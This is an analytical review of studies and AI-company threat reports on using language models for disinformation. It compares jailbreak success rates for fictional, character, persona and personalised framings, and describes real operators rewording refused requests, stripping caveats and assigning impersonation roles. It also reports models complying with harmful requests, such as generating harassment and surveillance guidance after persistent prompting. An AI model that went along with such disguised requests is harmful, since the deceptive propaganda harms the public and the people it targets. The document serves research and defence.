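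Two oddities in the appendix are reasons for caution. For Qwen3-30B and Llama3-70B, the five rates average 89.8% and 87.6%, about ten points above the jailbreak rates in the main results. The appendix also divides the results by motive. In all nine models, the rate for each of the four motives is 0.3 to 0.7 points above the rate for a corresponding jailbreak. Financial motives correspond to assigned roles, for example, and political motives to ignoring instructions. Motive and jailbreak are unrelated ways of dividing the data, so this pattern is very unlikely to be a coincidence and suggests a mistake in one of the tables.

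GPT-5's five rates do average to its main figure of 75.3%, so the comparison between roles and unrelated text may well be sound, but it is worth repeating before anyone relies on it. The paper's claim that models are most likely to write political fakes depends on the table of motives and is equally uncertain.

### Whether a disguise makes the article worse

A disguise is less useful if the model complies but writes a poor article, so Kaneko and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4 score every usable article on eight aspects. These include how far it contradicts the original, how hard its claims are to check, how closely it resembles professional news and how strongly it urges readers to act. The abstract gives the top score as 5, but the five-point scale starts at 0, so the maximum is 4. For pairs of articles that native speakers ranked by harm, the models' scores had a correlation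 of 0.68 with the human rankings, a reasonable but imperfect match.

Multiplying the success rate by the mean harm score gives the average harm per request, if a refusal counts as zero. For GPT-5:

| Request | Success rate | Mean harm score | Success × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named as fake news | 0.102 | 3.3 | 0.34 |
| Not named | 0.512 | 2.9 | 1.48 |
| Jailbreak | 0.753 | 2.6 | 1.96 |

GPT-5's articles scored lower as it refused less, but the extra compliance far outweighed the drop in score. If the jailbroken articles had kept the score of 3.3, the last product would have been 2.48. The actual product was about a fifth lower because the articles were weaker.

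The product applies to someone who makes each request once and accepts the result, but an operator can try again. At a success rate of 10.2%, a usable article takes about ten attempts on average, which software can make quickly. At 75.3%, it takes fewer than two. These averages assume that attempts are independent, and repeating a request doesn't help if the model refuses it every time. In *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, GPT-4o in Microsoft's Copilot refused 15 of 50 requests for false medical text over four rounds of prompting and fulfilled the other 35. Two DeepSeek models fulfilled nearly all of theirs.

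The product is also a poor measure of whether anyone would believe the article. The harm scale gives more points to an article with open bias and calls to hostile action than to one that changes only one figure, although the second might fool more people. It also gives more points for larger topics. An article about a city council decision gets only 1 out of 4 for the scale of its topic, so Tull's story about the ducks would score poorly there even if everybody in Marrowby believed it.

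Each average also covers only the articles that passed the filter, and different requests pass in each setting. The few openly fake articles that GPT-5 agreed to write may have been unusual. The scores therefore don't show that the same article gets weaker when the user disguises the request.

Kaneko and colleagues nevertheless call the loss of quality inherent to a trade-off between evading refusal and producing harmful text. Their other results give this limited support. GPT-5 is the only model whose score fell at both steps. For six of the nine models, the jailbroken articles scored higher than articles from the plain request, and for Claude 4 they scored the same. Gemini 2.5's harm score rose from 3.1 to 3.3 as its success rate rose, and the product of the two was 2.56.

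In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied credibility instead of harm. They had four models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, write 10,794 texts about recent events in fields such as health and elections. They requested a slight slant in some prompts, noticeable spin in others, and one-sided text designed to mislead in the most adversarial ones. GPT-4o-mini then estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how credible an average reader would find each text.

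The mean credibility score fell from 0.840 for a slight slant to 0.811 for spin and 0.806 for text designed to mislead. The share of texts that GPT-4o-mini rated as likely to be shared rose from 76.1% to 78.7%, while the share that met the researchers' thresholds for both credibility and sharing barely changed, from 75.3% to 76.6%. An openly manipulative request may produce less believable text, but the difference is only about a quarter of the usual variation between texts.

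The experiment is also weak evidence about outright lies. Two annotators checked 150 of the texts that met both thresholds and found 114 true, 28 unverifiable, 8 misleading and none that they could show to be false. GPT-4o-mini's credibility scores also correlated only weakly with human ratings (0.22). Still, the result is compatible with JailNewsBench, where describing the task as fake news usually raised the harm score, because a ranting article can score as more harmful and be less credible to a reader.

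### Regions and languages

The JailNewsBench paper contradicts itself on regional differences. The abstract states that models' defences were significantly weaker for English and for US-related topics, but the results section reports that defences were strongest for US news and generally stronger in English-speaking regions. The results section is probably right, because the introduction also reports lower harm scores for English and US news. These comparisons use harm scores, which rate the articles that models wrote rather than how often they refused.

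Kaneko and colleagues translated the articles and instructions from the 26 non-English-speaking regions into English and found no significant improvement in defence. No region's average score changed by more than 0.16. This was an indirect test of a simple explanation, that developers do most of their safety training in English. Something about the news itself, such as how much a model knows about local people and institutions, may matter more than the language of the request.

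The choice of regions limits how widely these results apply. To reduce the risk of misuse, the researchers left out unstable countries and those with laws against fake news, and used articles from 2020 and 2021. The test included only one African country, South Africa, and none in the Middle East. The researchers also note that a model's training data may cover what really happened in older stories, which would make fabrications easier to spot than in current news.

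### Characters and fiction in health misinformation

*Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* (Modi, Alex and colleagues, 2026) tested fictional framing, which JailNewsBench leaves out. The study used 90 prompts about six false health claims, including that sunscreen causes cancer and that vaccines cause autism. Thirty asked for the misinformation directly, 30 used a character and 30 used a fictional setting. In November 2025, the researchers entered each prompt in a new conversation on the public websites of six chatbots. Two reviewers counted an answer as disinformation only if it presented the claim as fact without a correction or disclaimer.

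| Chatbot and model | Direct | Character | Fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.5) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini (3.0 Pro) | 0% | 100% | 93% |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 47% | 70% | 83% |
| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 47% | 93% | 80% |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 63% | 33% | 83% |

Across the six chatbots, the average compliance rate rose from 26% for direct requests to 49% with a character and 57% with fiction, but these averages don't describe any of the chatbots well. Gemini refused every direct request and fulfilled almost every disguised one, so a test of direct requests alone would have ranked it level with Claude. Grok was less likely to comply with a character and more likely to comply with fiction. ChatGPT and Claude resisted every prompt, although 0 out of 90 is compatible with a true compliance rate of up to about 3% on similar prompts.

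GPT-5.1 wrote nothing false here, although GPT-5 readily wrote fake news in JailNewsBench. The different model version may explain this, as may the way each study reached the model. Modi and colleagues used a public website, where the company may add its own filters, while Kaneko and colleagues used a programming interface. The subjects also differed, since "vaccines cause autism" is a more familiar falsehood than an invented crisis at a regional rugby club. The health results are therefore weak evidence of how even the two best-performing chatbots would handle local news.

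The results also show that a model's name can be a poor guide to how often a product will comply. Copilot, running GPT-5, complied with almost half of the direct requests, while ChatGPT, running the closely related GPT-5.1, complied with none. The study did not separate the effect of the model from that of the website. It also tried each prompt only once, in English, and took the prompts from a 2023 benchmark that developers may have been able to train against.

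Framing raises compliance less when a plain request already works. In *Generating and Analyzing Tweet-Style Disinformation with LLMs*, Shalan, Ernst and Hopfgartner (2025) tested 24 false claims on GPT-3.5 Turbo and two open-weight models, Vicuna and WizardLM, using a plain request and three jailbreaks for each claim. The models supported the false claim in 68% of the 288 answers. The most effective jailbreak, asking the model to play an unrestricted character, worked only about as well as the plain request. Pretending that the model had special access worked worst and led GPT-3.5 to refuse more often. A single researcher labelled all the answers, so nobody else checked the borderline cases.

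*Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that models broadly complied without any special prompting. It also cites an earlier test in which GPT-3 fulfilled 80 of 102 requests for false tweets and 99 of 101 for accurate ones.

### Adding a target profile

Two studies found that models were modestly more likely to write a false story when asked to tailor it to a group such as pensioners or students.

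In *Evaluation of LLM Vulnerabilities to Being Misused for Personalized Disinformation Generation*, Zugecova, Macko and colleagues (2024) asked six models for news articles on six false narratives, such as the claim that planes spray chemtrails. Each request specified no audience, named one of seven groups, or named the group and described it in detail. The groups included parents, rural residents and European conservatives. Three attempts at each request produced 2,268 texts.

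The researchers report refusal rates of 5.2% without a profile, 4.5% with a simple one and 3.5% with a detailed one. These appear to be shares of all the texts, because they add up to roughly the overall refusal rate of 13%. If so, the rates within each type of request were about 15.6%, 13.5% and 10.5%, and a detailed profile removed about a third of the refusals. Most refusals came from one model, Gemma-2-27B, which refused 66% of the time, while no other model refused more than 7% of the time. The overall result therefore depends heavily on that model.

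Leite, Arora and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on a much larger scale in *A Multilingual, Large-Scale Study of the Interplay between LLM Safeguards, Personalisation*. They combined six countries, five generations and five political positions into 150 profiles. They then used 324 false narratives to collect about 1.6 million texts from eight models in English, Russian, Portuguese and Hindi. They count an answer as a jailbreak if it contains a fluent article and no refusal or warning, even when the prompt uses no trick.

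By that definition, the jailbreak rate rose from 78.2% without a profile to 82.2% with one. Gemma-2-9B's rate rose ten points, from 53.5% to 63.6%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose less than one. Llama-3-8B's fell slightly, from 76.1% to 74.7%, although according to the abstract, personalisation raised the rate in all the models. The effect also varied by language, from almost eight points in English to 0.1 in Hindi.

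These rates leave out malformed texts, which matters for the weaker models. Vicuna's rate with a profile is 93.7%, but 30.1% of its texts with profiles were malformed, so only about 66% of all its answers were usable. The researchers labelled 424 texts themselves and used hand-written rules and a small model for the rest. On the human-labelled sample, that model's macro-F1, a measure of classification accuracy, was 0.85 out of 1. If its mistakes were more common in one condition than in the other, they could explain part of a four-point difference.

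Neither study can show that the profile itself lowered refusals, because adding a profile also makes the request longer. Leite and colleagues also told the models to be as specific as possible and to mention nationalities. Zugecova and colleagues acknowledge that prompt length may have influenced their result. A fair control would add the same amount of harmless text to the requests without profiles. The JailNewsBench result for unrelated news suggests that such a control could change the results considerably.

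Personalisation did not seem to weaken the articles' rhetoric. Using automated classifiers, Leite and colleagues found an average of about 3.0 persuasion techniques in articles written without a profile and 4.3 in those that models had successfully tailored. These counts do not measure whether readers found the articles more convincing.

In the study, the eight models most often refused narratives about religion, health and crime, and complied most readily with those about justice and the economy. So a model that performs well on vaccine myths could be considerably easier to use for a false story about a bank.

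### Politeness and system prompts

Small changes in wording can affect compliance even when the content of a request stays the same. In *Emotional prompting amplifies disinformation generation in AI large language models*, Vinay, Spitale and colleagues (2025) invented a character named Sam, a bad person who likes to spread disinformation. They asked four OpenAI models for social media posts that Sam could write about 11 subjects, including vaccines and climate change. The requests were polite, neutral or impatient. Two of the researchers checked all 19,800 posts for false or misleading content.

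| Model | Polite | Neutral | Impolite |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci-002 | 78% | 67% | 59% |
| davinci-003 | 90% | 86% | 44% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 94% | 77% | 28% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 99% | 94% |

Politeness strongly affected GPT-3.5 Turbo's compliance, but the differences for GPT-4 were small and not statistically significant. For both results, the system prompt called the model only an AI assistant. When it called GPT-3.5 Turbo a helpful assistant, compliance with impolite requests rose from 28% to 94%, so the system prompt could cancel almost all of the effect of tone.

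The paper's methods section describes that second system prompt only with the words "helpful assistant", but its results section describes an assistant for researchers fighting disinformation. If the longer description is correct, the change also introduced a research framing, and we can't tell whether the framing or the word "helpful" made the difference.

The evidence for politeness itself is weaker than the size of the effect suggests. Each tone had only one basic wording. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the polite and impolite versions after the researchers asked for one that a model would probably fulfil and one that it probably would not, so the two might differ in more than courtesy. A post counted as a success even if the model attached a warning that it was false, though an operator could delete the warning. Every request included Sam, so the experiment cannot show how much the character contributed.

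A system prompt can also hide the persona or framing from the person using the chatbot. Modi and colleagues cite a 2025 study in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, led by some of the same researchers, which assessed how easily malicious system instructions could turn models into health-disinformation chatbots. A patient could ask such a chatbot an honest question and still receive misinformation.

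### How the results age

Modi and colleagues used the 2023 benchmark to compare successive versions of the same chatbots, and their results show that updates can weaken safeguards as well as strengthen them. Claude produced no health disinformation in response to direct requests in 2023 or 2025. ChatGPT and Google's chatbot produced some in 2023 but had stopped by November 2025. Copilot refused every direct request in 2023 but fulfilled almost half in 2025.

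All these tests of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini used models that have since been superseded. Vinay and colleagues used OpenAI models up to GPT-4, and OpenAI has deprecated the two older ones. The studies of target profiles used GPT-4o, and Leite and colleagues also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok-2. Even GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have successors, so their figures show how those chatbots behaved in late 2025.

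Kanaan and colleagues did test a newer model, Gemini-3.6-Flash, but on whether it would act on misinformation rather than write it. They asked it to act on 196 false notices, using simulated tools for tasks such as making payments. It carried out the harmful action in 48% of cases, but in only 29% when they first asked it to rate the notice's credibility. The prompt around a request therefore still affected what this model did.

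Results for open-weight models stay relevant for longer. Once Tull has downloaded Llama3-8B, he can keep using it after Meta releases newer versions, and later safety training will not change his copy.

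## What propagandists have asked AI models to do

Researchers chose the personas and framings in the experiments, but evidence of what real propagandists ask for comes mainly from OpenAI and Anthropic, which can read the requests people send to their models. In its first report on influence operations, published in May 2024, OpenAI exposed a website carrying personal details of Chinese dissidents and linked it to Spamouflage, a Chinese propaganda network.

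Three threat reports from 2026, two by OpenAI and one by Anthropic, describe a total of 15 cases. In most of these, the operators asked for ordinary-looking work or were open about their aims. The clearest attempts to disguise a request came after a model had refused it. Neither company mentions an operator who pretended to be writing fiction.

### Ordinary requests with the purpose unsaid

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. Users in the first group asked in Chinese for short English comments and images that blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. Accounts on X posted these in the voice of ordinary Americans, with links to real news stories about the electricity market. One request was for comic strips based on a real regional newspaper's reporting.

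The deception was about who was speaking, and the claims in such a request can all be true. Data centres do use a lot of electricity, and OpenAI itself calls the debate about them legitimate. OpenAI does call one claim entirely false, that someone had compromised ChatGPT users' data. It came from a connected set of X accounts, none of which seems to have posted text written by ChatGPT.

The same users also posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers, clerks and investors. They asked ChatGPT for messages to a YouTuber that encouraged a former Chinese police officer living in America to talk about the country's policy failures. A novelist might ask for dialogue in any of these voices. The invented identities were meant for the people who would read the messages, so the requests did not depend on deceiving the model.

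One of Anthropic's cases, from Kenya, shows how similar this work can be to marketing. A user asked Claude for exactly 50 tweets at a time, some praising the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices and others describing the opposition as falling apart. The user told Claude to make them look like spontaneous comments rather than a coordinated campaign. The user also applied the same template to retail brands, with a link in every fifth post. Often the user had already drafted the tweets and only wanted Claude to make them sound more human.

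Many requests had even less to do with writing false news. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator who ran a local radio station's output had Claude write employment contracts requiring loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, reported that Russian operatives used the chatbot to update their bosses. Their operation, one of two described in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, also used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents. But much of what the operation's invented research centre published was original work by employees who apparently did not know who they were working for, according to Antoniuk (2026) in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

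A model trained to refuse false claims would have no reason to refuse a contract or a progress report, and it would have trouble with many of the posts. OpenAI's *Operation “Nine–emdash Line”* (2025) describes accounts, possibly linked to a Chinese operation, that mostly asked for English-language social media posts. Some were about Vietnam's alleged effect on the environment in the South China Sea, a subject that a conservation group could raise in good faith. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes focusing on patterns of behaviour rather than isolated exchanges with a model, an approach that suits requests like these.

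### Rewriting text that already exists

Threat reports repeatedly describe propagandists using AI models for editing and translation. Anthropic traced one network of about 70 invented news sites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The network's software sent Claude articles by legitimate journalists and had it rewrite them with a political slant, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite directions for different audiences. The prompts specified a data format, an exact length and three or four links per article, as an honest web publisher's prompts might.

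OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a simpler use of ChatGPT by an operation in Argentina, whose users translated articles from Russian into Argentinian Spanish. The articles were about Konstantin Rudnev, a Russian whom the Argentinian authorities had arrested as an alleged cult leader. Other users in the network generated comments on the articles. One Russian-speaking user edited a rebuttal of a critical magazine story, and the rebuttal appeared the next day under the name of an apparently Spanish-speaking journalist.

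In a case involving Russian state media, Claude had marked some claims as unverified, and the user told it to drop the caveats and present everything as confirmed. Anthropic describes this as laundering certainty, although it does not say outright that Claude complied. The user gave no excuse or fictional setting for the request. An editor could reasonably give a junior reporter the same instruction if someone had since confirmed the claims.

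Operators also asked models to make text look less machine-written. A user, probably from Russia, who wrote articles about African politics told ChatGPT to write in the style of a human journalist and sometimes to avoid em dashes, which many readers associate with AI. By the time a Ghanaian website published one of the articles, someone had removed ChatGPT's dashes, which garbled the text. The operator in the Central African Republic likewise told Claude to avoid its usual formatting. The instruction to write like a human journalist was probably meant to fool readers rather than to get the request past the model, although it resembles an assigned role.

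### The Malaysian platform

Anthropic's case GTG-84005 is the most detailed account of an operator who worked around refusals. The operator used Claude to build and run a commercial platform for manipulating Malaysian politics. Anthropic linked it to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, which denies any involvement. The platform was presented as a tool for cyber intelligence and countering disinformation, but the operator's own documents advertised a "military-grade" system for political operations.

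Claude helped with most parts of the platform. One part combined census and electoral data with millions of voter records to target people in all 222 parliamentary constituencies along divisions of race, religion and royalty. Another managed about a thousand fake X accounts, which behaved like real people's accounts for a while before the operator used them. A dashboard let the user set how many artificial views each target received. One request was for a million views on the prime minister's account, to support him.

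The operator also produced dossiers of allegations against an opposition politician and several civil-society organisations. Claude looked for evidence to support the allegations against named people and found none. Anthropic concluded that the operator had made those allegations up.

The platform's news site, Malaysia Pulse, whose domain dates from May 2026, laundered articles in two ways. Its software collected genuine Malaysian reporting, had Claude rewrite each article several times, and published the result under invented bylines. The site also republished articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned outlets, including Sputnik, Xinhua and CGTN, without naming the source, so that they looked like independent Malaysian journalism. The second method removes an article's attribution but need not change its claims, so it fits the looser definition of laundering better than Carrasco Rodríguez's.

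Claude refused some of the operator's requests, fully or partly. It identified one dossier as material for political defamation and objected to language that openly suggested a psychological operation. The operator then negotiated what Anthropic calls "sanitized wording" and kept building towards the same capability.

This fits what Kaneko and colleagues found in JailNewsBench, where models complied far more often if the request did not describe the task as fake news. The operator kept going after rewording the requests, but Anthropic publishes neither the original wording nor the sanitised version, and it doesn't report how many of the reworded requests Claude accepted, so we don't know how much the new wording helped.

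The platform's cover story raises a similar problem, because Anthropic says the platform posed as an effort to counter disinformation but doesn't specify whether the pretence was for Claude, for customers or for anyone who came across the website. If the operator told Claude this story, it would be the closest any of the 15 cases comes to a research framing.

The operator in the Central African Republic reworded requests too. Claude had helped design a system for scoring the radio station's staff on their articles, but objected that the scores gave weight to politics. The operator gave the political criteria neutral names and kept the scoring. The operator also wanted to name real people as militants to provoke the security forces into acting against them, and Claude refused. The operator then switched to a version based on anonymous sources. Anthropic does not report how Claude responded.

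A refusal may only delay a persistent user, although the only case in which Anthropic clearly states that persistence worked involved surveillance, not misinformation. Claude refused to produce a weekly report on suppressing unrest for a Chinese user. After further prompting, it wrote guidance that named ten private citizens for the authorities to control, including by intercepting petitioners and monitoring people's movements.

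### The campaign against Japan's prime minister

Other operators went ahead without the model. OpenAI banned a user with links to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. Takaichi had publicly criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia.

The user already had a plan with six parts:

- post and amplify negative comments about Takaichi
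- attack her position on immigration, partly through complaints to politicians from fake email accounts in the names of foreign residents
- use fake accounts and local internet users to create pressure over the cost of living
- accuse her of far-right leanings
- stir up anger about American tariffs, to distract from relations with China
- spread positive comments about conditions in Inner Mongolia

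ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan, and the user stopped writing. At the end of the month, the user returned with a status report on the campaign and asked ChatGPT to polish it. The report covered the first five parts of the plan but did not mention Inner Mongolia. It also claimed that the operators had asked Japanese influencers for support.

OpenAI found evidence that the campaign had taken place. From late October, a hashtag from the status report, roughly meaning "right-wing symbiont", had appeared in small numbers on X, Blogspot and the art-sharing site Pixiv, alongside memes about Takaichi's supposed far-right connections. In November, other accounts posted the same memes with a more natural Japanese version of the hashtag.

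Nobody outside the operation knows which AI models, if any, it used in place of ChatGPT. OpenAI judged that the memes did not come from its models, but one Pixiv account's page listed four of its five cartoons as AI-generated. One of the user's monthly reports described teams in the province testing two Chinese open-weight language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, as well as YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. OpenAI could not confirm this, and the claim was about the province's work in general, so it doesn't show that any of these models were used in the campaign against Takaichi.

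The refusal kept ChatGPT from improving the plan, but it did not stop the campaign. ChatGPT did edit the user's regular status reports, even though they described covert operations quite openly. The editing probably did little for the propaganda, but OpenAI learned a great deal from the reports. If the user had taken those elsewhere as well, OpenAI would have known about the plan but might never have learned that anyone had carried it out.

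ChatGPT also refused to write personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known online as Teacher Li, for the users who were posting about data centres. But it did not refuse consistently. The second group in OpenAI's June report, which mainly criticised American tariffs and technology policy, used it to generate large batches of comments that included harassment of Chinese dissidents and antisemitic tropes.

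Several of the refusals in these reports involved an attack on a particular person, such as Takaichi, Li or the supposed militants in the Central African Republic. Models may react more strongly to a named victim than to a false claim, or the companies may consider such refusals more worth reporting. In at least one case involving attacks on a named person, Anthropic doesn't mention a refusal. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, who used Claude to write articles, spread fabricated and defamatory claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the 2025 parliamentary election. Anthropic doesn't specify whether Claude wrote those claims.

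### Operators who hid very little

One person in Gaibandha, a district of Bangladesh, ran a Bengali fake-news operation with a program named fake_news_3.py. According to Anthropic, the program prompted Claude to write a fixed batch of 15 headlines, three detailed false stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. The operator produced at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image prompts.

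Further software turned the stories into audio and video and scheduled the videos for YouTube. The operator intended the material for livestreams on YouTube, Facebook and TikTok. It was aimed at rural supporters of the Awami League, the party that lost power in Bangladesh's 2024 uprising, especially people with limited literacy. The stories accused the party's opponents of being foreign agents and of favouring Taliban-style government. Anthropic found no proof that the Awami League directed or paid for the work.

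The operator wrote that the content should be "hot and aggressive" and simple enough for villagers, and that no one knew the news was fake. Anthropic does not print the prompts, however, so it is unclear whether the hundreds of requests Claude fulfilled openly asked for fake news. The program's name does not settle this, because a model does not normally see the name of the program that calls it, and the words "fake news" may have appeared only in the operator's own files. The wording matters because that label greatly reduced Claude 4's compliance in JailNewsBench. Anthropic mentions no refusals in this case, but it does not say there were none.

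The operator did hide the scale of the work, rotating through 29 Claude accounts to try to avoid usage limits and detection by Anthropic. The operator would have needed to do this even if Claude had never refused anything.

Iranian operators also hid their location from Anthropic but disclosed it to Claude. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so they registered with foreign phone numbers and connected through virtual private networks (VPNs), which conceal a user's location. They then repeatedly told Claude their real locations, institutions and jobs. They used Claude to write campaign plans and manuals for state propaganda bodies, and to make official messages look like the work of foreign writers or independent news sources. During the 2026 war between Iran, the United States and Israel, one of their campaigns attributed false claims to American research institutions, including RAND and Brookings.

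Some of OpenAI's users were just as frank. One of those criticising American tariffs described the accounts they ran as a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform, and told ChatGPT to write content that would benefit China. The user writing about African politics explained that an article proposing Angola's president for the Nobel Peace Prize was meant to antagonise Donald Trump's team. In the Argentinian operation, a user in Pakistan asked ChatGPT for help following instructions to post 20 times a day from each fake account. A user linked to the Russian network Rybar asked it to edit a proposal for what appeared to be an election interference team in Africa.

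The companies don't explain why operators are so open about their purpose. A model writes more useful text when told what the text is for, so hiding the purpose may make the results worse. Some operators may also have assumed that nobody would read their conversations.

### Roles that gave the purpose away

Assigned roles do appear in Anthropic's report, but they seldom hid anything from the model. The last two examples in this table come from its cases on surveillance:

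| Who assigned the role | Role given to Claude | What Claude had to do |
|---|---|---|
| An operator whom Anthropic links to officials of the United Arab Emirates | A persona named "Deadshot" | Follow a file describing an operation to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood worldwide |
| People linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group | A real activist | Imitate him in live political conversations with his contacts |
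| A China-based operator recruiting informants in Syria | An Arabic-speaking expert | Check deceptive messages for dialect and psychological effect |
| A local Chinese state security bureau | An intelligence analyst serving the state | Write briefings on dissidents and civil society groups abroad |

The experiments used fictional characters to give models an excuse for writing something harmful. The Deadshot file repeated the operator's real mission across hundreds of sessions. The people who impersonated the activist had Claude read about 8,400 of his Telegram posts to learn his style, then told it in Persian that it was now him. As far as Anthropic knows, his contacts did not realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account.

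These roles may still have made Claude more willing to comply, since a role can weaken refusal without concealing anything. Anthropic reports no comparison with the same requests sent without the role, which is what would test this. Its account shows that operators found roles useful for keeping a long project consistent or for copying a person's voice, and a role can help with either even if the model would have complied without it.

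### Limits of the evidence

All 15 cases involve people who were caught, and operators are easier to catch if they describe a water army to ChatGPT. If Tull tells a chatbot that he is writing a comic novel and never mentions his real plans for the duck story, his account will look much like a novelist's. The absence of fictional framing from these cases is therefore weak evidence of how often propagandists use it.

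The companies also needed help to find some of the operations, so one that nobody else had noticed might have lasted longer. OpenAI began investigating the articles about African politics after a lead from Meta. Anthropic found the Kenyan operator through a tip from OpenAI, and the one in the Central African Republic through investigators at the All Eyes on Wagner project.

Each company sees only the work done on its own service. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that returned after an earlier ban and also used other companies' AI tools to make videos. The user writing about Africa asked ChatGPT for prompts to use in Google's Gemini. The threat reports are bound to underrepresent open-weight models, which operators can run unobserved.

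A company then chooses which cases to publish. Anthropic presents nine of the influence operations it has found, and none of the three reports gives the total number of requests for propaganda that a model received, refused or fulfilled. Without those totals, nobody can calculate a real-world equivalent of the attack success rates in the experiments, or tell whether a refusal described in a threat report was typical or exceptional.

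The companies have their own interests too. In June, OpenAI reported on people who criticised data centres, which it needs, and on a connected network that attacked OpenAI by name. This doesn't justify dismissing its findings, and OpenAI acknowledged that the operators were exploiting concerns many Americans already had. Both companies also publish some unflattering details. Anthropic admits that in one of its Chinese surveillance cases, Claude complied over many sessions without anything stopping it.

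Threat reports usually describe prompts instead of quoting them. This makes a successful request harder to copy, but it also means researchers cannot try the Malaysian operator's sanitised wording on another model, or judge whether an honest user might have written the same thing.

Some of the evidence comes from the operators themselves, who may exaggerate. The Chinese user's status reports were meant to show a boss how well the work was going, and OpenAI acknowledges that it can neither prove nor disprove everything in them. In the Malaysian case, dashboards recorded millions of views for one senior official's account, but Anthropic could not verify the figure.

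Outsiders can check some of the companies' claims, because both companies name websites or social media accounts, and OpenAI shows published posts that match text from ChatGPT. The link between a user and a government or company is harder to check, because it often depends on account data that only the AI company holds. Even with that data, OpenAI could not establish exactly whom the users criticising American tariffs worked for, or why Chinese operators chose an American model. News coverage doesn't necessarily add an independent check. For example, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) attributes its description of the refusal to OpenAI, which could see the conversation.

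The dispute over the Malaysian platform shows how hard it can be to establish who is behind an operation. On 11 September 2026, BBS Bilisim denied any involvement in the activity or knowledge of it. According to Malaysiakini's *Istanbul tech firm rejects claims it abused Claude AI* (2026), the company was investigating whether someone, possibly a former associate, had used its name or digital assets without its knowledge. It said it would file a criminal complaint once it had initial findings.

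Anthropic reported that the operator had pursued a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, the MCMC, but found no evidence that the operator succeeded. Utusan Malaysia's *MCMC nafi manipulasi sentimen politik* (2026) reported the regulator's denial that it had taken part in any activity to influence political sentiment. The MCMC is now investigating a case in which it appears as a possible customer, so it is not a wholly independent judge of Anthropic's claims.

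The regulator, MCMC, has also had little information to work with. On 18 November, The Star's *MCMC seeks details from Anthropic over alleged AI use in political manipulation* (2026) reported that the regulator was seeking more information from the company. Five days later, the deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, told parliament that Anthropic had not replied. *No progress in AI political influence probe as MCMC awaits Anthropic response* (Morden, 2026) reported that an MP complained that Teo had given the same answer on 11 November. Teo replied that she could say more only if there were new developments.

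## Fake journalists, experts and research institutes

Readers can seldom check the facts in a news story, so they judge it partly by who wrote and published it. Mina (2026) points out in *Iran's Borrowed Faces* that newsrooms work hard to check facts but also depend on the assumption that contributors are who they claim to be. An operator who exploits that assumption can make a claim more credible without adding evidence.

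Suppose Tull adds an expert to his story about the clockwork ducks, Dr Prudence Mallow of the Marrowby Institute for Pond Studies. If he invents her, she can't object, but she has no reputation until he gives her a photograph, a biography and some earlier articles. If he uses the name of a real zoologist instead, the zoologist already has a reputation but may find out and object. He could also set up the institute and pay honest researchers to work there. Their genuine work would make whatever else the institute published seem somewhat more respectable.

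Operators used all of these methods in 2025 and 2026, and the AI model did a different job in each case.

### Seven journalists who did not exist

In October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had banned the ChatGPT accounts behind an Iranian operation it named Bogus Bylines. The operators had placed almost 100 articles in real publications under the names of seven invented journalists. Most were supposedly American freelancers covering international affairs, human rights or conflict, while one, "Noah Lamington", lived in New Zealand according to his invented biography. The earliest article OpenAI found dates from July 2025, and publication sped up in March 2026, after war broke out between Iran, Israel and the United States.

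The operators created online histories for several of the fake journalists. "Michael Harrison" had pages on Medium, X and Facebook, and a professional biography written by ChatGPT. "Ervin B. Hoskins" had accounts on four social networks. As Mina observes, an editor who looked up one of these names might find earlier articles, a biography and several profiles that seemed to confirm one another, although the same people had made them all.

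According to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026), the name Michael Harrison had already attracted attention in March, when Meta, the owner of Facebook, stopped an Iranian campaign. But the operation kept getting articles published until October.

The operators used ChatGPT mainly as an editor. They wrote their instructions mostly in Persian, gave it articles in English and asked it to assess them against a particular publication's submission guidelines. ChatGPT suggested changes, the operators approved them, and ChatGPT wrote a covering email to the publication's editor. The operators also used it to draft internal reports and produce batches of social media comments.

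Some coverage overstates ChatGPT's role. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of a Washington Post story, describes about 100 AI-generated articles, but Mina and Antoniuk report that ChatGPT improved drafts the operators supplied. The number of outlets is also uncertain, with Newsroom America reporting at least 20 and Antoniuk roughly a dozen.

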